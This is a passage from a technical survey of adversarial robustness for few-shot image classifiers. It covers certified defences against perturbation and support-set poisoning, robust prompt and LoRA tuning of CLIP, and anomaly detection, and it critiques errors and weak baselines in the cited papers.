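If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the noisy copies of the old and new images come from almost the same distribution, so their average features are almost the same. To turn this into a bound, take any direction v of length 1 in pixel space. As the image moves along v, g changes at a rate equal to the average of f(x + η)(η·v)/σ². Since f has length 1, this rate is at most the average of |η·v|/σ². The number η·v is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and its average absolute value is σ√(2/π). Therefore

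L = √(2/π)/σ ≈ 0.80/σ

whatever the network and however many pixels the image has.

If c₁ is the nearest prototype and c₂ a rival, the distance from g(x) to the boundary between them is

γ = (‖g(x) − c₂‖² − ‖g(x) − c₁‖²) / (2‖c₂ − c₁‖)

and the certified radius is γ/L, or about 1.25σγ. For example, suppose the smoothed features are (0.6, 0.3) and the prototypes are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). The squared distances are 0.05 and 0.41, so γ is 0.21. With σ = 1, no perturbation shorter than 0.27 can change the prediction.

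The paper's printed formula for this calculation squares ‖c₂ − c₁‖, although its proof leads to the unsquared length. In the example, squaring would raise γ from 0.21 to 0.25. If the code has the same error, it overstates the radius whenever the two prototypes are less than one unit apart.

The procedure also checks only the two nearest prototypes, but a more distant prototype can have a nearer boundary. Suppose a query lies at 0 on a line, with its own prototype at 0.1 and rivals at 0.5 and −0.55. The boundary with the more distant rival is at −0.225, which is closer to the query than the boundary with the nearer rival, at 0.3. A valid certificate must use the smallest γ over all rivals.

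### What the averaging costs

The average runs over infinitely many noisy images, so the user has to estimate it from a sample. Pautov and colleagues start with 1,000 noisy copies of each query and add more until they can tell which prototype is nearest, up to a limit of 500,000. Sampling error makes the estimated average look farther from a prototype than the true average is. To correct for this, they compute two independent averages, subtract the prototype from each, and take the dot product of the results. Its expected value is exactly the squared distance between the true average and the prototype.

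The guarantee is therefore statistical. Leaving aside the two flaws, the method at its default settings has at most about a 0.6% chance of overstating the distance to the boundary for each query in a 5-way task. It gives no answer for 1.2% to 3.8% of queries, because the two nearest prototypes remain too close to separate. On one V100 graphics card, a query takes about 0.04 seconds with 1,000 samples and 4.7 seconds with 100,000.

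Pautov and colleagues tested a ProtoNet with a four-layer backbone on CUB, CIFAR-FS and Mini-ImageNet, using 500 images from each. They show certified accuracy only as curves, without exact numbers. They also attacked the smoothed network and report that it performs well even against 20-step PGD. However, that attack was weak, because its 20 steps could only just reach the edge of the perturbation budget.

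### Small radii and a different norm

These certificates cover perturbations up to a certain Euclidean length, while most attacks on few-shot classifiers limit the change to each pixel value. On an 84×84 colour image with values from 0 to 1, the radius of 0.27 in the example covers every attack that changes each value by at most 0.47/255. The usual attack budget of 8/255 is 17 times larger. The certificate also covers some attacks outside that budget, such as changing only one value by 0.25.

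More noise increases the radius, but it also makes the image harder to recognise. A perturbation at 8/255 can have a length of 4.6 on Mini-ImageNet. With σ = 1, a certificate that covers it would require γ to be at least 3.6. Feature vectors of length 1 and their averages are never more than 2 units apart, so no query could have such a certificate. Even σ = 1 is a lot of noise if pixel values run from 0 to 1. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) cites a 2020 paper on the same difficulty, *Random smoothing might be unable to certify ℓ∞ robustness for high-dimensional images*.

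Newer backbones have not removed this limit. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify large pretrained networks without retraining them. One is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to give images and matching text similar features. The certificate guarantees that the cosine similarity between the clean features and the smoothed features of the attacked image stays at or above 0.5. If s is the average similarity between the features of the clean image and those of its noisy copies, the radius is

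σ(Φ⁻¹((1 + s)/2) − Φ⁻¹(0.75))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With s = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, this gives 0.30.

Ordinary CLIP features change a lot under noise, and the average radius at σ = 0.5 was only 0.10. Adding a small denoising network before CLIP and a correction network after it raised the average to 0.46. Xia and colleagues trained both networks on images from the 50 ImageNet classes they tested on, so the gain may be smaller on the unfamiliar classes of a few-shot task. They did not test few-shot tasks, although their rule for choosing the most similar text would also work with fixed prototypes scaled to length 1. Each image needed 10,000 noisy copies.

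In their experiments, the proof covered 37.2% of images for perturbations of length 0.5, but neither PGD nor Auto-PGD pushed any image below the similarity threshold at that length. At length 8, 79.8% of images stayed above the threshold under PGD, but only 5.4% did under Auto-PGD. PGD therefore made the defence look much more robust than it was at length 8, and the certificate probably underestimates its robustness at short lengths.

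### Trimming the distances to poisoned supports

Certificates against support poisoning can work without noise by bounding how many images the attacker alters instead of how much each one changes. *FCert* does this by replacing the prototype. For each class, it measures the distance from the query to each of the class's support images, discards the K′ smallest and K′ largest distances, and averages the rest. It then chooses the class with the smallest average.

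With five shots and K′ = 2, only the middle distance remains. Suppose a query of class A has these distances to the support images:

| Class | Sorted distances | Score | Worst score, one image altered per class | Worst score, two altered per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

To raise A's score, the attacker does best to replace its nearest images with very distant ones, which moves the middle of the list one place to the right for each image replaced. To lower B's score, the attacker replaces its most distant images with very near ones. Even with two images altered in each class, A's score of 4 is below B's 5, so the prediction is certified. With three altered, the attacker controls the middle distance and the guarantee no longer holds. With an untrimmed average, one altered image could be enough to change the prediction, because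 changing A's nearest distance from 1 to 100 would raise its average from 2.4 to 22.2, above B's 7.

The bound holds for any altered images, even if the attacker knows the whole system. It is also tight, because some attack that alters one more image per class can change the prediction or produce a tie. That attack needs no unusual images, since it can replace some of A's images with copies of the one farthest from the query and some of B's with copies of the one nearest to it.

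The number of shots limits this protection. K′ can be at most (K − 1)/2, rounded down, so tasks with one or two shots get none. In an experiment on bird photographs with 15 classes, 15 shots and K′ = 5, accuracy was 98.0% with clean supports. An actual poisoning attack reduced it to 94.0% with four images altered per class, 53.6% with six and zero with eight.

Trimming costs almost nothing. With CLIP features, classifying a query took 0.36 milliseconds, compared with 0.34 for ProtoNet.

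### What class names add

An attacker who poisons the support images may still be unable to change the names of the classes. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, use this in a method called LeFCert. CLIP turns a phrase such as "A photo of a dog" into a text feature vector, and the method gives each class the score

R = P + λ · Q · d(query, text)

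where P is the sum of the trimmed distances from the query to the support images, Q is the trimmed average distance from the support images to the text, and λ is a constant, set to 25. The class with the lowest score wins. The distance d(query, text) does not depend on the supports, so poisoning cannot change it.

Suppose the worst possible poisoning makes P equal to 0.9 for the true class and 0.7 for a rival. The lower score wins, so without the text the rival would win. Suppose also that Q is 0.72 for the true class and 0.70 for the rival, and that the query's distance to the text is 0.70 for the true class and 0.78 for the rival. The full scores are then 0.9 + 12.6 = 13.5 for the true class and 0.7 + 13.65 = 14.35 for the rival, so the true class still wins.

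Lai and colleagues wanted the text to count for more when the support images lie close to it. Their first formula, which uses similarities, does this. The final one uses distances and has the opposite effect, because Q shrinks as the images approach the text. The certificate remains valid despite this.

They tested LeFCert with CLIP on 5-way 10-shot tasks. The table gives certified accuracy when the attacker may replace a given number of the 50 support images:

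| Dataset and method | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS, FCert | 85% | 80% | 72% | 61% | 37% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS, LeFCert | 99% | 99% | 99% | 96% | 90% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS, LeFCert-C | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 94% | 0% |
| TieredImageNet, FCert | 88% | 82% | 76% | 64% | 49% | 0% |
| TieredImageNet, LeFCert | 99% | 96% | 93% | 85% | 71% | 0% |
| TieredImageNet, LeFCert-C | 99% | 97% | 95% | 91% | 85% | 0% |

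A certificate for four altered images in total also covers two altered images in every class, because each comparison involves only the predicted class and one other class. With ten shots per class, two images are 20% of each class, the same share that Oldewage and colleagues poisoned in their main experiments. LeFCert therefore guarantees 90% accuracy on CIFAR-FS against any attack of that size, including one that replaces whole images.

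The exact figures are uncertain because each dataset's results come from a single task with 100 queries per class. Another test used ten tasks per dataset but only 50 queries in all. In that test, with three images altered, LeFCert's certified accuracy was well above FCert's on all three datasets, at 96% against 72% on CIFAR-FS, 92% against 70% on TieredImageNet and 84% against 66% on CUB.

It is less clear how much the support images contribute to that lead. A classifier that compares queries only with the class names has no support images to poison, so its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy however many the attacker alters. It would easily beat LeFCert when five or more images are altered, since LeFCert's certified accuracy is then 0%. Lai and colleagues compare LeFCert with FCert and two voting methods, but not with a classifier that uses only class names.

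### Shared budgets and tiny perturbations

LeFCert-C, the variant in the table, certifies many queries together. Certifying each query separately assumes the attacker can choose a different poisoned support set for each one, but in practice all the queries share one. Suppose one query is misclassified only if the attacker alters two images of class A, and another only if the attacker alters two of class B. An attacker limited to two images can cause either error, so neither query can be certified separately. But the attacker cannot cause both, and LeFCert-C can guarantee that at least one query stays correct.

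LeFCert-L assumes a limit on both the number of altered images and the Euclidean length of each change. With σ = 1 and a length of at most 0.1, the smoothing bound of Pautov and colleagues implies that each altered image's smoothed features move by at most 0.08. LeFCert-L can therefore certify predictions even when the attacker alters most of a class's images. Another variant, LeFCert-LD, removes some of the added noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images. On TieredImageNet, it reached 48% certified accuracy with seven altered images and 28% with nine, where LeFCert has 0%.

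The attacker in this setting is very weak. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.1 can shift about 650 of the 150,528 values in a 224×224 image by one brightness step each. With three altered images, LeFCert-LD's certified accuracy on TieredImageNet was 74%, while plain LeFCert reached 92% against arbitrary changes. LeFCert-LD, the smoothed version, is therefore useful only when the attacker alters too many images for trimming to work.

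LeFCert-LD is also slow, taking just over an hour on ten TieredImageNet tasks with 50 queries, compared with about five seconds for LeFCert. Even 1,000 noisy copies per image may be too few. By Lai and colleagues' formula, sampling error at 95% confidence can shift a distance by 0.086, slightly more than the attacker can. The algorithm printed in their paper for the bound allows only for the attacker's shift, so the certified accuracies of the smoothed variants may be too high.

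### What the proofs take for granted

The poisoning certificates require a clean query, while the smoothing certificates for ProtoNet require clean supports. *FCert* suggests combining the two kinds of defence in future work. A search of 2026 preprints found no such combination for few-shot image classifiers, and no newer certificate against poisoned supports. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) addresses poisoned training data for text generators instead.

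Poisoning certificates also assume a clean backbone. If an attacker has tampered with the network, it can give a query misleading features that place it closer to the support images of the wrong class, even when those images are clean. The certificate would still guarantee that altering a few support images could not change the prediction, but the prediction would be wrong. *FCert* considers the risk limited because known attacks on a backbone's training data either affect only a few chosen images or require control of the whole dataset. But users who download a pretrained network usually cannot check what it was trained on, and neither FCert nor LeFCert tests it for tampering.

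## What protects large pretrained models adapted with a few examples?

Most of the backbones in the experiments above learned from a few dozen classes of small photographs. A user with a handful of labelled images now often starts from a much larger model such as CLIP, which learned from about 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP can classify an image without any labelled examples by comparing the image's features with a class vector for each class. A class vector is the text features of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". The user improves on this by fitting a small number of new parameters to the labelled images and keeps the model's own weights fixed.

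These parameters usually take one of three forms. Prompt tuning inserts learned vectors into the model's input, either in place of the words "a photo of a" or among the patches of the image. An adapter is a small extra network that modifies the features. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W:

h = Wx + γBAx

If W is 768×768, it has 589,824 weights. With a 2×768 matrix A and a 768×2 matrix B, the user fits only 3,072.

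### What a small update can change

CLIP's original training included no attacked images, and the user has few images to make up for this. Tuning a text prompt changes only the class vectors, as refitting a head does, so it cannot reduce how far a perturbation moves the image's features. Image prompts and LoRA can, because they change the computation inside the image encoder. But they must learn to do so from a few images per class, and adversarially fine-tuning a whole MAML network on 25 images barely helped.

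The tests below usually cover all the classes of a dataset at once, up to 1,000 for ImageNet, instead of five, so 15% robust accuracy can be far above guessing. The perturbation budgets are also mostly smaller than in 5-way tasks, from 1/255 to 4/255.

### Prompts learned from attacked images

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, proposed FAP, which learns two image prompt vectors in each of CLIP's first nine layers and derives the text prompts from them. Its loss is

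CE(clean scores, label) + λ · (cos(z, z′) + 1) · KL(clean scores, attacked scores)

Here CE is the cross-entropy loss, z and z′ are the image features of the clean and attacked copies, and KL measures how much the predicted probabilities for the two copies differ. The KL term penalizes different predictions on the two copies, as in TRADES. The factor in front of it is larger when z and z′ are similar, so training also pushes them apart. If KL is 0.5, the product falls from 0.95 to 0.55 as the cosine falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

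The evidence for pushing the features apart is weak. In an ablation, it raised robust accuracy by 1.5 points on the classes used for tuning and by 2.5 points on other classes. Both gains are smaller than the corresponding standard deviations across three runs in the main results, which were 2.2 and 2.6 points.

Zhou and colleagues also found that this kind of loss can fail when the image prompts are derived from the text prompts. The KL term sometimes fell to zero early in training because the prompts had made the scores for clean and attacked images equal without making them correct. Deriving the text prompts from the image prompts prevented this, because the text prompts could then change less freely.

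Training used 2-step PGD and testing used 100-step PGD, both at 1/255. With 1 to 16 labelled images per class, FAP had higher average natural and robust accuracy over 11 datasets than the other prompt methods tested. Zhou and colleagues also tuned on half of a dataset's classes (the base classes), with 16 images per class. They then tested on both the base classes and the remaining ones (the new classes), which the model had to recognise from their names. FAP reached 70.52% natural and 38.05% robust accuracy on base classes, and 49.58% and 21.86% on new classes.

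FAP also needs much less computation than an earlier method that tuned only image prompts. The earlier method took 49.9 days on one graphics card to train on all of ImageNet, and reached 25.21% robust accuracy on other datasets. FAP took 0.71 days to train on 1.25% of the images, and reached 25.06%.

### Raising the strength of the attack during tuning

Umrajkar (2025), in *DAC-LoRA*, applied adversarial training to LoRA updates, as *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) had done before. DAC-LoRA begins with weak attacks and strengthens them as tuning proceeds. It measures an attack's strength by how much further the loss could rise within the budget:

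c = ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x)·g

where x is the clean image, x′ is the attacked image and g is the gradient of the loss at x′. Suppose an image has two pixels, the budget is 1 and the gradient is (3, −1). The best perturbation, (1, −1), would raise the loss by about 4. A perturbation of (1, 0.5) raises it by 2.5, so c is 1.5. PGD stops as soon as c falls below a threshold, which starts at 0.1 and falls steadily to zero. Early in tuning PGD therefore stops after very few steps, and later it has to come close to the worst perturbation.

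The loss is the cross-entropy on attacked images plus a term that pulls the features of each image's clean and attacked copies together. FAP pushes those features apart instead, and no experiment compares the two choices on the same model.

These results are for four datasets, with four shots and the larger of two CLIP backbones. The last column comes from a second test, in which Umrajkar trained and tested DAC-LoRA at 8/255.

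| Dataset | LoRA on clean images, natural / robust | LoRA with fixed PGD, natural / robust | DAC-LoRA, natural / robust | DAC-LoRA at 8/255, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 95.16% / 29.19% | 82.60% / 61.01% | 94.20% / 72.86% | 65.27% |
| DTD (textures) | 63.73% / 6.68% | 37.59% / 19.50% | 55.20% / 31.44% | 22.93% |
| Oxford Pets | 80.99% / 10.08% | 4.80% / 3.24% | 81.98% / 44.45% | 27.45% |
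| UCF101 (human actions) | 80.44% / 4.00% | 1.14% / 1.14% | 71.85% / 37.75% | 26.38% |

When attacks were at full strength from the start, tuning failed on two datasets, leaving the model little better than guessing. DAC-LoRA, which strengthens attacks gradually, avoided this. However, the comparison doesn't show that the gradual increase alone made the difference, because the fixed-PGD version may also have lacked the feature term.

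The perturbation budget is also unclear. Umrajkar describes the main test as 20-step PGD at 8/255, but elsewhere lists the same DAC-LoRA figures under 2/255 and lower ones under 8/255. The smaller budget is more plausible for these figures. If DAC-LoRA was tested at 2/255 and the two baselines at 8/255, part of its lead comes from facing a weaker attack.

More images did not reliably help. Going from 4 to 16 shots raised robust accuracy by 6 to 10 points at 2/255 but lowered it at 8/255 in seven of eight combinations of dataset and backbone. Umrajkar reports only PGD attacks and presents the work as a proof of concept.

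### Why tuned prompts fail on new classes

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, studied APT, an earlier method that learns a text prompt by minimising the loss on attacked images. As tuning went on, the loss under attack stayed low on the base classes but rose on the new ones. They blame shortcuts, which are features that resist the attack and separate the base classes but don't help to identify other classes.

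They illustrate this with two features. The base classes have their centres at (1.5, 3) and (−1.5, −3), and only the first feature is meaningful. An attacker who can shift each feature by 2 units can defeat a classifier that uses only the first feature, since 1.5 is less than 2, but not one that uses only the second. Adversarial training therefore favours the second feature. On new classes the second feature's sign flips, so the centres are (1.5, −3) and (−1.5, 3). A classifier with weights (1, 2) scores the first class's centre at 7.5 before the flip and −4.5 after it, so it gets the new class wrong even without an attack.

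Their method, ADAPT, learns a target prompt, which the user keeps, and decoy prompts that are meant to absorb the shortcuts. In each round, the trainer attacks the images once with 3-step PGD, using the target prompt. It then updates a decoy to lower

CE(attacked images, decoy) + 0.01 · cos(t_d, t_H)

and the target prompt to lower

CE(attacked images, target) + 30 · ‖t − t_H‖₁ + 0.05 · cos²(mean t, mean t_d)

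Here t, t_d and t_H are the class vectors from the target prompt, the decoy and an ordinary phrase such as "a photo of a dog", and the means run over the classes. The decoy has to classify attacked images while moving away from the ordinary meaning of the class names. The target prompt has to stay close to that meaning and at a right angle to the decoy. After training, the user discards the decoys, so classification takes no longer than with APT.

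In an ablation, removing the penalty for leaving the ordinary meaning reduced robust accuracy on new classes the most, from 15.65% to 12.54%. Removing the right-angle term reduced it to 13.16%.

Chen and colleagues also prove that shortcuts cannot change a prediction on a new class if

m > 2a + 2Bu

where m is the margin by which the meaningful part of the image's features favours the right class, a is the furthest any class vector has moved from its ordinary phrase, B is the largest possible shortcut part of the image's features, and u is the largest shortcut part of any class vector. With a = 0.02, B = 0.3 and u = 0.05, for example, m must exceed 0.07.

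This assumes that the margin survives the attack, which a certificate like those in the previous section would have to prove. ADAPT's loss also does not enforce the condition on u, because it constrains only the average class vector. If two class vectors have equal and opposite shortcut parts, those parts cancel in the average.

Results on real image features give some support to the underlying idea. On DTD, Chen and colleagues split CLIP's image features into a part learned from the base classes and a remainder. The learned part had higher robust accuracy on base classes (15.74% against 9.78%), while the remainder did better on new classes (14.98% against 10.65%).

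### ADAPT's few-shot scores

Chen and colleagues summarise few-shot performance by the harmonic mean of natural accuracy, a, and robust accuracy, r:

H = 2ar / (a + r)

The harmonic mean of natural and robust accuracy stays close to the smaller of the two, so a model with 80% natural and 0% robust accuracy scores 0, although its ordinary average is 40. The scores here are over 11 datasets under 100-step PGD at 4/255. ADAPT-M is a version of ADAPT that learns image prompts as well as text prompts.

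| Method | 1 shot | 4 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT | 17.40 | 21.91 | 29.02 |
| FAP | 19.55 | 22.77 | 28.39 |
| ADAPT | 19.04 | 23.37 | 29.53 |
| ADAPT-M | 19.96 | 24.78 | 30.11 |

With one shot, ADAPT-M's score of 19.96 reflects 38.06% natural and 13.53% robust accuracy, so the score is higher than the percentage of attacked images the model labels correctly. Its scores with four and sixteen shots correspond to robust accuracies of about 17% and 21%. Without any tuning, the same backbone had 33.67% natural and 10.79% robust accuracy, for a score of 16.34, so one labelled image per class added less than three points of robust accuracy. The choice of method matters less than the number of images, since the four methods are within three points of each other at every number of shots.

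### How much the backbone contributes

The untuned backbone had some robustness because it was TeCoA, a version of CLIP that Mao and colleagues had adversarially fine-tuned. Chen and colleagues started all four methods from TeCoA, so their setup is closer to robust transfer than to adapting an unprotected model.

Zhou and colleagues describe their backbone simply as pretrained CLIP. Both teams tested FAP on the same 11 datasets with 16 shots, 100-step PGD and a budget of 1/255, so their results give a rough measure of what the robust backbone adds:

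| Model | Base classes, natural / robust | New classes, natural / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with FAP | 70.52% / 38.05% | 49.58% / 21.86% |
| TeCoA, no tuning | 54.38% / 40.07% | 55.57% / 41.64% |
| TeCoA with FAP | 72.36% / 57.27% | 56.62% / 43.34% |
| TeCoA with ADAPT-M | 72.18% / 56.56% | 61.21% / 45.89% |

Switching to a robust backbone raised FAP's robust accuracy by about 19 points on base classes and 21 on new ones. Without any tuning, that backbone was more accurate under attack than tuned CLIP. The two teams' training settings differed somewhat, but probably not enough to explain gaps of this size. On the robust backbone, FAP's prompts added 17 points on base classes but less than two on new ones.

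At 4/255, tuning does little or no good on new classes. The table shows the averages over 11 datasets under PGD, with AutoAttack results for new classes on ten of them:

| Method on TeCoA | Base, natural / robust | New, natural / robust | New, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 44.51% / 14.62% | 42.16% / 16.14% | 14.5% |
| APT | 58.62% / 27.40% | 30.13% / 10.96% | 9.4% |
| FAP | 58.00% / 27.96% | 39.77% / 16.17% | 13.4% |
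| ADAPT | 60.04% / 27.48% | 38.98% / 15.65% | 13.8% |
| ADAPT-M | 56.82% / 28.52% | 41.39% / 17.76% | 15.2% |

The averages in the AutoAttack column are corrected, because the printed ones appear to be the total over ten datasets divided by eleven. The PGD and natural averages from the same test match the main results only under that assumption.

ADAPT recovers most of the robustness that APT loses on new classes, but does not raise it above its level before tuning. Only ADAPT-M exceeds that level, by 1.6 points under PGD and 0.7 under AutoAttack. Robustness on new classes matters mainly to a user who will later add classes by name alone. On the classes with labelled images, all the methods nearly double robust accuracy.

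The classes here are also "new" in a weaker sense than in the Mini-ImageNet tests. They were absent from the tuning data, but CLIP's 400 million training images must have included many cats, cars and flowers.

A larger backbone had a much bigger effect. In a test on ten datasets at 4/255, an untuned TeCoA model with a larger image encoder had 40.04% robust accuracy on new classes, more than twice ADAPT-M's result with the smaller encoder. Tuning the larger model with ADAPT-M raised robust accuracy from 35.48% to 57.70% on base classes, but only to 40.83% on new classes.

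One result seems to contradict the importance of a robust backbone. On OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, ADAPT reached 35.57% robust accuracy on base classes at 4/255 using only a text prompt. Chen and colleagues do not mention adversarially fine-tuning that model. If they did not, the result would need checking with a stronger attack, because a text prompt only moves the class vectors, which should not be enough to produce this robustness.

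ADAPT has also been tested against an adaptive attack, which uses the decoys to pick the three wrong classes most likely to confuse the target prompt and then runs PGD towards each. The attack lowered robust accuracy from 27.48% to 23.62% on base classes and from 15.65% to 13.66% on new ones. These modest drops are believable because the deployed classifier is an ordinary network, with no extra component that could mask its gradients.

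### Few-shot anomaly detection on a frozen backbone

In some applications, the labelled images show only normal objects, and the system must flag anything unusual. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* studies factory inspection with DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels. The system cuts each image into 14×14-pixel patches and stores the features of every patch from a few normal images. A test patch is suspicious if its features are far from all the stored ones, and the image's score is the mean of its largest 1% of patch distances.

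The nearest stored patch can change at each step of an attack, which makes the gradient noisy. The attacker therefore trains a small network to predict the distance to the nearest patch, and uses PGD on that network's gradient to raise the scores of normal images and lower those of defective ones. The table gives the chance, in percent, that a defective image scores higher than a normal one, with four normal reference images and a perturbation budget of 8/255. PatchGuard is an earlier system, adversarially trained on the full training set.

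| Dataset | Clean | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with defence | PatchGuard, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.5 | 25.8 | 76.2 | 68.3 |
| VisA | 91.2 | 24.9 | 61.8 | 75.8 |
| MPDD | 78.7 | 32.1 | 59.4 | 70.6 |

The undefended detector does worse than guessing because the attack reverses the ranking instead of scrambling it.

The defence leaves DINOv2 unchanged and has two parts. The first scores eight copies of the image, seven of them shifted by up to 7 pixels in each direction, and takes the median score for each patch. Shifting the image changes how it is divided into patches, which weakens an attack tuned to one division. The second part is a feature purifier adapted from Dong and colleagues' design. It is trained only on the few normal images, using noisy and attacked versions of them.

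Four images are enough to train a purifier here because each image has 1,024 patches. With four noisy copies and one attacked copy of each image, the purifier can learn from up to 20,480 pairs of features. A classifier that represents each image by a single vector would provide only 20 pairs.

Detection depends mostly on the purifier, which scored 78.4 alone on MVTec-AD, compared with 53.7 for the shifts alone. Adding the shifts to the purifier lowered the detection score by about two points but helped locate defects, raising a standard measure of overlap from 52.8% to 64.4%. With four reference images, the full defence lowered the score on clean images by at most 2.4 points.

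The defended score on VisA rose from 51.6 with one reference image to 62.0 with eight. With one image, the defence did little more than stop the ranking from reversing. On MVTec-AD, the adaptive attack described earlier cut the four-image score to 67.1, slightly below PatchGuard's score under plain PGD. On the other two datasets, adversarial training with many images was clearly better even before the adaptive attack.

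### Models that learn from examples in their input

The transformers that Kumano studied need no tuning, because they learn each task from labelled examples in their input. A defender could therefore do all the adversarial training before releasing the model, which suits users who cannot run it themselves.

The support for this idea is mostly theoretical. Kumano and colleagues showed in 2025 that a transformer with one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the usual mechanism, can adapt robustly to unseen classification tasks after adversarial pretraining. Kumano's 2026 proof extends this to several layers. Under mild conditions, idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps also finds the robust solution, so the theory covers how the model learns as well as what it could represent. But linear attention lacks much of what makes large image models work.

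*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) tests attacks that alter the examples instead of the query, as in support poisoning. The models were eight-layer GPT-2-style transformers, and the tasks were synthetic regression problems. Adversarial training on altered examples made the models more robust, which is encouraging because regression with corrupted data is hard even for purpose-built algorithms. More examples helped when the attacker could alter a fixed number of them, but not when the attacker could alter a fixed share.

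Neither line of work includes tests on images. In a synthetic regression task, the inputs are already the numbers the model needs. An image classifier must first extract features from thousands of pixels, and small perturbations do most of their damage at that step.
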